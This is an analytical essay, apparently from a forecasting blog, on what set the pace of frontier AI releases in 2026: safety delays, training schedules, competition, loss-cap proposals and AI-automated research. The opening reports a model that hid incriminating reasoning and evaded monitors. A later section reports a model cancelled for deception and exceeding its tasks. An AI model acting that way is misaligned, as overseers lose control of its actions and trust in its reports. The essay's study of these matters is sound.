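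Both Astra and GPT-4 had weeks or months of testing, but OpenAI compressed a much larger programme into Astra's last month. In a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI also found that Astra had become harder to monitor. The model was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released Astra without solving this problem, partly because the model broke fewer safety rules overall and partly because most of the successful evasions happened when testers had asked for them.

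### When safety changed a release date

Anthropic split its strongest model into a restricted version and a public one. It gave limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and on 9 June it released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards. The gap was between 40 and 69 days, depending on which day in April the Preview was released. Safeguards may account for only part of it, because Anthropic probably did more post-training in between.

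In its largest change of plan, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it also went beyond its assigned tasks without checking back for directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. A model that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions, so this failure was especially relevant to the planned product.

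The next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra had launched in October, the gap would have been 28 to 58 days, so cancelling it added 17 to 47 days. GPT-6.2 Astra could be a corrected version of the cancelled model or a separate one.

The gap between OpenAI's main versions barely reflects the time spent on safety testing and approval. OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, one day after cancelling the larger model. A company with several models in progress can fail one and still release another that month.

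In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. Releases were probably slower than OpenAI had intended, but they weren't slow by its past standards. The last three intervals between main GPT versions before that statement averaged 44 days, compared with 51 for the previous three.

### Delays inside the company

Holding back a public release doesn't have to slow the next model unless the company also stops work internally. Otherwise, staff can keep using the unreleased model to write code and run experiments, and training can continue.

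After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the security work as a source of "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for more secure environments.

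The two-week pause applied to RL training on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI held back some larger runs, intended for future versions of Astra, for longer. The full August delay may therefore have affected later models, not the one OpenAI released in September. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 81 days after the large run restarted, although OpenAI doesn't identify which model came from that run.

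OpenAI permanently stopped using at least one model. Fortune (2026) reports that an unnamed, unreleased model played a key part in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI later deactivated it. Release dates therefore don't reflect its removal.

Some of the new requirements will slow every run a little. OpenAI now monitors all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If a three-week RL run spent all its time generating attempts and OpenAI added no chips, the run would take about 25 days. Using spare chips could avoid most of the delay. An alert about a critical security boundary can also stop work, because staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

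OpenAI has also moved some approvals earlier in the development cycle. A model has to pass an alignment test before staff can use it internally. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It was still working on a framework for this, and described full safety cases, like those in aviation, as a distant goal.

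Safety checks during training could shorten final testing by catching problems earlier. They also create more points at which a safety failure could stop the training run, which is already over by the time the finished model is tested.

### Governments and embedded evaluators

In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the report. GPT-5.6 followed GPT-5.5 by 77 days, OpenAI's longest gap between main versions that year, but most of that time had passed before the request became public.

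Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June may have been a similar case. In a personal blog post, *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, Vonk (2026) attributes the suspension to the US government. If Vonk is right, a government can also change a model's effective release date after launch.

The leading American developers have since signed a White House accord on superintelligence. Sam Altman, as quoted by Mowshowitz, described it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safer systems. Such an agreement does not by itself create a waiting period, but future standards might. OpenAI has also called for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment.

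European law adds duties but no general approval step for these models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers must also prepare technical documentation for EU officials, according to CIO Dive's account of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets such rules. Developers can write most of the documents while training and testing the model, so this work should add little time unless the evaluations reveal a problem.

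California requires large developers to publish how they manage risk. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. According to 机器之心, policy specialists quickly began discussing Sam McCandlish's statement that most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with fewer operations than that. Rules tied to training compute may miss some of the strongest models if developers keep finding ways to train them with less.

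Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could save time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced such access for six METR staff. OpenAI followed with four organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Evaluators who already have accounts and know the company's systems can examine checkpoints during training, instead of waiting for the developer to hand over a nearly finished model. But they may also find more problems, which take time to fix.

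### Proposals to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. It proposed three steps. Anthropic committed only to the first, embedded evaluators, and asked the rest of the industry to join it in the other two.

In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on pretraining loss combined with other measurements, and not train models past it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They would then set another limit and repeat the process. The first condition might be to replace current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, which Pachocki expects to become less reliable.

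Pachocki didn't choose a number for the limit, but he expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's internal November model was at 0.732. If log-perplexity keeps falling at the recent rate, which METR estimates at 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the average rate since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, reaching 0.70 would take almost ten months. Developers may therefore have only a few months to agree on a limit before OpenAI passes it.

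They would first need a common measurement. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Testing every model on the same text and dividing its total loss by the number of characters would remove most of that difference. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, AI Futures Project researchers Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a neutral organisation could easily produce a shared test set.

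Anthropic's Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's proposal but objected to relying on loss alone. A loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). He also worries that companies would turn to heavier RL.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how to cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its measured loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text with a Z. An auditor would notice that, but a change of tokenizer or training objective would be harder to judge because a developer might have a good reason for it.

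Kaplan would also track the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measurements reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, but developers can take some of them only after much of the training is over. They can measure pretraining loss earlier, when stopping would save more compute. Using both kinds of limit would therefore work better than using either alone.

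### What a limit would do to the intervals

A cap on loss would mainly lengthen the time between stronger base models. Developers could still release new products every few weeks, improve their post-training, and pretrain cheaper base models with the same loss, much as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Ivanov estimates from open models that a loss cap could at most halve the speed of progress. The best models have recently taken about 98 days to gain three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 52% of that speed, Ivanov's central estimate, the same gain would take about 188 days, even if the release interval stayed at seven weeks. The estimate may not hold if companies move all their effort into post-training.

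Larsen and colleagues support the cap but consider it weaker than other proposals. They think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build more capable systems under the cap. Lorica mentions a related problem. Companies could use the waiting time to discover better training methods, which could produce a sudden jump in capability if the limit ended or one company broke it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient pretraining. Compliance would be harder to check than a loss score, because a researcher can test many ideas in small runs.

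A required wait between finishing a model and deploying it would delay each release but would not necessarily lengthen the interval between releases. Suppose a developer finishes a model every seven weeks and has to hold each one for twelve. The first release would come twelve weeks late, but after that the public would again get a new model every seven weeks, each twelve weeks old. The interval would grow only if the wait slowed development, for instance by also keeping staff from using the new model to build the next one.

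Anthropic plans to postpone a pretraining run, which would delay one base model and everything that depends on it. To permanently lengthen the intervals between generations, the company would have to add a similar delay to each generation.

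## Which stage sets the pace of new models?

Post-training mostly sets the pace of public releases, because a developer can sell several improved versions of one base model. The pace of new base models depends on how much compute a company gives to pretraining. Competition can affect which week a nearly finished model comes out.

### A worked schedule

Suppose a developer needs four months to prepare a base model, four to pretrain it, three to post-train it and one and a half to test it, for a total of 12.5 months. The developer has one cluster for pretraining, and enough staff and other chips to overlap the remaining stages of different projects. The table counts months from the start of the first project.

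| Model | Preparation | Pretraining | Post-training | Testing | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–4 | 4–8 | 8–11 | 11–12.5 | 12.5 |
| B | 4–8 | 8–12 | 12–15 | 15–16.5 | 16.5 |
| C | 8–12 | 12–16 | 16–19 | 19–20.5 | 20.5 |

The developer starts a new run on the cluster as soon as the last one finishes, so a new base model appears every four months even though each takes 12.5 months to make. On average, the developer has about three models in progress (12.5 ÷ 4).

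It also starts a round of post-training every two months. In month 10, for example, a second team starts a new round on model A's base, using better tasks and examples. The resulting version comes out in month 14.5, halfway between A and B, so customers get a new model every two months.

Changing one thing at a time shows which stages affect the intervals.

| Change | Full cycle | New base model every | Release every |
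|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Preparation takes 2 months | 10.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pretraining takes 2 months | 10.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Pretraining takes 8 months | 16.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Post-training takes 1.5 months | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Testing takes 3 months | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| A second, equal cluster | 12.5 | 2 | 2 |
| A post-training round starts every month | 12.5 | 4 | 1 |

Faster preparation, post-training or testing brings the next release forward once, but later releases come at the same intervals as before. Only pretraining time and the number of clusters affect how often a new base model appears. The frequency of public releases depends only on how often post-training rounds are run.

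The table assumes the developer adds staff where it needs them. If pretraining takes two months and preparation still takes four, two teams have to prepare models at once. Likewise, if testing takes three months, testers have to work on two models at a time. A developer with only one testing team could release a model only every three months, so testing would set the pace.

The length of a run matters less than it seems, because the developer could split its cluster in half and train two models side by side. Each run would take eight months, but a new base model would still appear every four months on average. The more general rule is:

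time between base models = compute per model ÷ compute available for pretraining each month

A large company can train a model in as little as a month, which is about how long 100,000 H100s take to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less compute than that to train.

### How outside estimates have aged

One outside estimate from 2024 was that a model is released about nine months after the chips are delivered, with three months for setting up the cluster, three for pretraining, and three for post-training and evaluation.

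The set-up time estimate is now out of date, because companies like CoreWeave and xAI have cut set-up to a few weeks. A developer with a working cluster can skip this step.

Three months is still a reasonable guess for a very large pretraining run, since outsiders usually estimate three to four months for the largest runs of 2026. Three months is also about right for the post-training and testing of Claude Fable 5.2, but GPT-5.5 may have needed only a little over a month for those stages. Allowing three weeks for set-up, three to four months for pretraining, and one to three months for post-training and testing lowers the total estimate from nine months to between five and eight.

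A participant in the same discussion considered a much longer delay, in which developers of larger models would spend 12 to 18 months on evaluation instead of six to eight. So far, developers have shortened evaluation instead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability.

### Five explanations

People explain the pace of releases in five main ways, and each leads to a different prediction.

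| What sets the pace | What should happen if this is right |
|---|---|
| Pretraining time | Releases become more frequent only when training runs get shorter |
| Supply of compute | Companies with more chips release models more often |
| Post-training | Several releases share a base model, and products improve without a better base |
| Research ideas | Progress speeds up after a new method and spreads from company to company |
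| Competition for customers | Rivals release models close together, including small improvements and price cuts |

Several of these can be true at once. Post-training can make frequent releases possible, for example, while competition makes them worthwhile.

### Pretraining time and compute

Pretraining time does not explain how often new models are released. On Epoch AI's trend, training runs were getting 1.4 times longer each year, a rate at which their length would double in about two years. If run length controlled releases, the gaps between them should have doubled too. Instead, the typical gap at OpenAI fell from more than 100 days in 2023 and 2024 to about seven weeks in 2026.

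Training runs in 2026 may well have been shorter than the trend predicts, but even a run of three to four months would be at least as long as GPT-4's, which reportedly took 90 to 100 days.

The length of a training run could still limit how often new base models appear. OpenAI's base models came four to seven months apart in 2026, which would leave time to do large runs one after another. Anthropic's internal models came closer together, so it was probably doing several runs at once or using much shorter ones.

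More compute doesn't reliably produce more releases. DeepSeek made four releases in 153 days from a base model pretrained on 2,048 chips, while Meta, one of the five big American spenders on data centres, went 368 days without a new flagship.

Leading companies are short of chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called dividing them up "pain and suffering" (Fortune, 2026). In April, Anthropic secured more computing capacity from Google because its own was strained (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI is a drama company. Will that hurt its IPO chances?*).

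Chip shortages also affect which models a company can sell. Nesov, a forum writer who follows the supply of AI chips, expects companies to take years to install enough of each new chip generation. Nvidia has announced its large Rubin Ultra NVL576 system for 2027, but Nesov expects companies to install only a fraction of these systems in 2028 and most of them in 2029. Until then, companies like OpenAI, which lack access to Google's chips on a very large scale, would not be able to serve flagship models of the next size to all their users.

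If Nesov is right, a company could pretrain a very large model years before it could offer it cheaply to everyone. It might keep releasing smaller models in the meantime. The supply of chips would then limit the size of public models but not how often they are released.

### Post-training

The release record best fits the view that post-training sets the pace of new models. OpenAI released 15 main versions from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra on about six base models, and its products improved greatly while its pretraining loss barely changed. The pattern also holds outside OpenAI. Yann Dubois said in thetranscriptdesk's interview that there are far more post-trained open models than newly pretrained ones.

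In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Noah Faro, who leads technology at the AI finance start-up Farsight, told CNBC that most of the week's releases apart from Astra were point releases, according to IT之家. Muse Spark 1.3 came 28 days after its predecessor, and Gemini 3.8 Flash came 20 days after its own.

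This doesn't explain why companies choose a particular interval. A developer could collect six months of improvements into one release or put out a new version every month. Dubois was proud that OpenAI had focused on building one exceptional model, GPT-5.5, "within a specific timeline". That suggests the company had a date in mind and then decided which improvements could be ready by then.

OpenAI can also miss its release dates. 新智元's *ChatGPT突然改版！奥特曼：IPO不着急* (2026) described a rhythm of about seven weeks per model and reported that OpenAI's chief scientist said in June that GPT-5.6 would come out that month. It came out on 9 July, 11 weeks after GPT-5.5. The US government had asked for a staggered release after that statement, so the delay doesn't show that post-training took longer than planned.

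### Research ideas and the speed-up of 2024

New research ideas changed the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three: the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined mathematics index, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts.

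Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the data, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the earlier results, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test. Two straight lines performed best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Performance jumped immediately with reasoning models, then improved two to three times as fast as before. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

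The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change.

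The three measures that sped up are mostly about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

Frequent releases can make progress look faster because each improvement appears in the data sooner. To account for this, Epoch AI also ran the analysis with straight lines drawn between successive records. It still found an acceleration, so the speed-up isn't just a result of companies dividing their improvements among more models.

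When reasoning models appeared, developers were also doing much more RL and letting models use more compute on each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of the three. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had placed the change in April 2024, five months before the first public reasoning model, though a fitted date is unlikely to be accurate to the month.

The speed-up may also have reached companies at different times. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. On this view, the industry went through a single acceleration driven by large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI.

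Epoch AI's dated scores fit this account fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year up to Fable 5. These rates depend on the chosen endpoints, and Fable 5 was larger than the Opus line, so RL may not have caused all of the increase. Coding agents that helped Anthropic's staff may also have contributed.

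Anthropic's releases became more frequent before its progress sped up:

| Period | Average gap between releases | Gain in best ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 119 days | 15.6 points a year |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72 days | 8.6 points a year |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 | 51 days | 22.4 points a year |

The first period includes the jump that came with Anthropic's first reasoning model, and the second is short enough for errors in the scores to matter. But Anthropic did release models much more often without improving them any faster. New ideas explain changes in the rate of progress better than they explain the timing of releases.

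They may also explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss barely fell for two years while its computing power grew. 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining research. If that was the main problem, more chips or shorter runs would not have been enough.

### Competition and release dates

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, 23 days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28 days after its own GPT-5.1. Fortune (2025) called the model the first part of a counterattack and quoted Altman on rivals: "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." OpenAI could hardly have made a model from scratch in 23 days. It was probably already working on GPT-5.2 when Gemini 3 Pro came out, and competition affected when it finished and released the model.

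Summer holidays are a weak explanation for the pace of releases. Altman told CNBC on 3 September 2026 that all the companies were speeding up their releases, partly because everyone was back from summer. But Meta and Google had both released models that August, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had come out two days apart in August 2025.

Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told CNBC that it was no coincidence that so many companies had released models in the same week. He thinks they are competing for a share of customers' budgets and want to show developers that they are improving at least as fast as their rivals. Faro said that companies can guess each other's plans from the supply of cloud computing, and that news travels very quickly within the industry.

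GPT-6 Astra is a poor example of such timing because OpenAI had been holding it for safety work and cleared it for release only on 1 September, two days before the launch.

The longer record gives Abbasi some support. From the start of 2025 to the end of November 2026, OpenAI released 12 main versions, four of them within three days of one of Anthropic's. If the dates were unrelated, the expected number would be between one and two, with about a 6% chance of four or more. This makes coordination by imitation or gossip plausible but is far from proof, since companies might also choose similar dates to avoid holidays or fit around conferences.

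Competition is clearer in what the companies release. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic launched cheaper versions of their flagships within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40% less than Opus 5 and matched the more expensive Fable 5.1 on most work, according to *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it described as nearly as good as Astra at a lower price. Customers can benefit a lot from such models even when the best available performance doesn't change.

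Competition alone can't explain why new models come out more often. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already competing in 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic waited more than 100 days between models. Since then, post-training has given OpenAI and Anthropic more improvements to sell, and both companies have been preparing to go public, another reason to show constant progress.

Companies can also set goals for how soon they release the next numbered version. Soon after launching GPT-5, OpenAI said it wanted to release GPT-6 in less than the roughly two and a half years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6*. GPT-6 came out 392 days after GPT-5, less than half the previous gap.

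### Do companies hold finished models back?

Developers sometimes withhold models, mainly for safety reasons. Fortune had reported by 9 April 2026 that Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 came out at least 61 days after that report.

Some customers still get a less restricted version. *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted cybersecurity and life-science organisations. The public release date is a poor guide to when those customers could use the model's full abilities.

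Governments can also hold models back. When GPT-5.6 finally came out in July, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* said that the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it.

It is harder to tell whether companies keep finished models secret for commercial reasons. Anthropic's published scores show that it had stronger models internally than it sold. Its internal September model was already 2.4 points ahead of Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, and its internal November model was 6.9 points ahead. dprkay reads a rate of 29 points a year from METR's chart. At that rate, the 6.9-point lead is about three months of progress, much more than the three-week gap between the internal and public models in earlier pairs.

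Anthropic's internal models may have needed more post-training or safety testing, or they may have cost too much to serve to everyone. A three-month lead therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic had a model ready to release all that time.

A company that delays releasing a model loses ground as rivals improve. The best public models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so holding a model back for three months reduces its lead by about 3.5 points, which is more than the difference between many successive releases. A company might accept this loss for safety, or because it lacks the chips to serve the model, but it would need a good reason to hold back a finished model for long if it could afford to run it.

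## Would the training run become the limit if AI did the research?

The training run would become the limit at first. If AI made a developer's human work ten times faster and nothing else changed, the 12.5-month cycle in the worked schedule would still take about seven and a half months, and pretraining would take more than half of that time. But a developer can choose to train for less time, and better methods can make up for the lost compute. A shortage of compute for experiments may be harder to overcome.

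### What faster labour would shorten

AI can speed up work that consists of reading, writing and deciding. Models can write training code, draft data-filtering rules and check samples of what those rules remove. They can also build RL tasks and read thousands of test transcripts. During a run, they might find faults sooner, such as the rare PyTorch bug that OpenAI's engineers took a long time to isolate while training GPT-4.5.

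Other work has to wait for machines or for people outside the company. Coming up with ideas faster doesn't shorten a round of trial runs. Construction crews, volunteers in safety trials and government officials won't work ten times faster just because a developer has better software. RL falls in between, because the model has to finish its attempts before its weights can change, but a faster model finishes them sooner.

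Suppose the worked schedule divides as follows. The numbers are invented, like those in the schedule itself.

| Stage | Labour | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 3 months | 1 month |
| Pretraining | 0 | 4 |
| Post-training | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Testing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 7 |

Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computers, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process. If a share p of the time becomes s times faster, then:

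overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is 5.5 ÷ 12.5, or 0.44. With labour ten times faster, the cycle takes 7 + 0.55 = 7.55 months, a speed-up of only 1.66. Even infinitely fast labour would leave seven months of waiting, which limits the speed-up to 1.79.

New base models wouldn't appear more often, because the one cluster would still need four months to train each one. But each model might be a bigger improvement, since staff could try more ideas in the meantime. Public releases could become more frequent if teams prepared post-training rounds faster.

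The true speed-up could be higher than 1.66, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer rounds of them and so spends less time waiting. It could be lower if people have to check everything the AI does, or if AI researchers use chips that would otherwise train models.

### Training for less time

The main reply to this calculation is that developers choose to pretrain for four months. A developer can halve the run on the same chips by using half as much training compute, but the model will be worse unless better algorithms make up the difference.

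At Epoch AI's estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, regaining a factor of two takes:

ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63 years ≈ 7.6 months

Whitfill and colleagues estimate slightly faster progress, about 3.5-fold a year, which would cut the time for a twofold gain to 6.6 months. If AI systems doing the research raised the rate to tenfold a year, the same gain would take 3.6 months. The table combines shorter runs with tenfold faster labour.

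| Pretraining | Full cycle | Speed-up over 12.5 months | Time to regain lost compute, 3× a year | Time to regain lost compute, 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7.55 months | 1.66 | – | – |
| 2 months | 5.55 | 2.25 | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 1 month | 4.55 | 2.75 | 15.1 | 7.2 |

A developer that shortens its training run gives up some months of algorithmic progress once, but then gets every later model sooner. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the optimal run for much the same reason.

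Further cuts to the training run save less and less time. With a one-month run, the other stages take 3.55 of the 4.55 months. Halving the run again would shorten the cycle by only 11% and reduce training compute by another factor of two.

Tom Davidson made a similar argument in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a research note on what might happen once AI fully automates AI research. He concluded that retraining would slow an acceleration but not stop it, because a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. By his rough estimates, the acceleration would take about 20% longer if runs had already been getting shorter, and about three times as long if automation arrived suddenly while runs still lasted about three months.

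Many improvements don't need a better base model, as OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 showed. Davidson adds that developers can apply better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model almost immediately. AI systems doing the research could therefore keep improving a model, and use the improved version in their work, while the next base model was still training.

### Does research wait for people or for chips?

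The tenfold rate of algorithmic progress is based on the assumption that more research labour produces discoveries faster. It might not, because researchers have to test their ideas on computers.

Whitfill and colleagues' forecast assumes that computing power for experiments is the only input that drives research progress, so adding researchers, human or AI, has no effect. In their model, progress also slows as ideas become harder to find. They chose the assumption about computing power because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that it is contestable. If it is right, automating research would do little to shorten training runs.

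*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes instead that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. The pace of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so ten times as much labour makes algorithmic progress about 3.2 times as fast. At that pace, a developer could make up for halving its training run in about 2.4 months instead of 7.6. The gain would shrink as researchers used up the easier discoveries, unless labour also kept growing faster.

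METR has some direct evidence that experiments are expensive. In the summer of 2026, it had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most attempts, though METR thinks its set-up was inefficient and encouraged the agents to run too many experiments.

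METR also compared the agents with people, drawing on interviews with two prolific contributors. The interviews suggested that a person needs about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but even the best agents were better value than people only for about the first $3,000 of spending, after which they found improvements too rarely. The agents worked alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the result is a poor guide to what researchers and agents can do together now.

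### How much research AI does already

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. According to 新智元, the share was below 1% in February, 12% in May and 22% in July.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The second-highest rating, work that Claude "led", means the AI did most of a task from a general instruction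 while people supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

These ratings could all be wrong in the same direction, because one Claude model was judging the work of others. They also measure AI's share of the work, not how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% took up 26% of the time and Claude did it instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude's help with the rest could speed it up a lot more, or very little if people have to correct Claude's work.

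By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 times as many days as its human researchers, counting eight hours as a day, according to OpenAI measurements reported by 新智元. An agent can run for 24 hours, so one constantly busy agent per researcher would almost reach that figure on a weekday. The figure doesn't measure how much the agents achieved.

Code output is another weak measure, but a large increase can still be informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos had led its engineers to merge eight times as much code. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck and had taken half of everyone's time. Even instant coding could then have no more than doubled useful code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that the other work isn't such a strict limit or that much of the extra code is worth less.

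For METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on tasks that people had also attempted, and rated each task's difficulty by how long people took. In METR's original results, the length of tasks the best models could complete had doubled every four months. The update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

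The models did much worse at some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is also labour in the Amdahl calculation, so if AI makes coding ten times faster but leaves the choice of projects to people, less than 5.5 months of the cycle will become ten times faster.

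### Has AI made progress faster?

METR also tried to measure the effect on Anthropic's progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

They found that Anthropic's score on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the speed-up in late 2025.

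Outsiders can't check that guess. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, calculates that doubling overall progress would take four to nine times as much research labour, and perhaps ten times after several months of using up the easier ideas. Bigger training runs also contribute to progress, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the total, and by the square-root rule, the labour required grows with the square of that speedup. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase in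 their own productivity.

Self-reports are an unreliable basis for the estimate. In the spring, Anthropic's researchers said that Mythos made them four times as productive. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that METR had earlier found software engineers greatly overestimating how much AI helped them. He cites a much lower figure of 1.6 from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's finding surprised Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

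### Or did large-scale RL arrive at different times?

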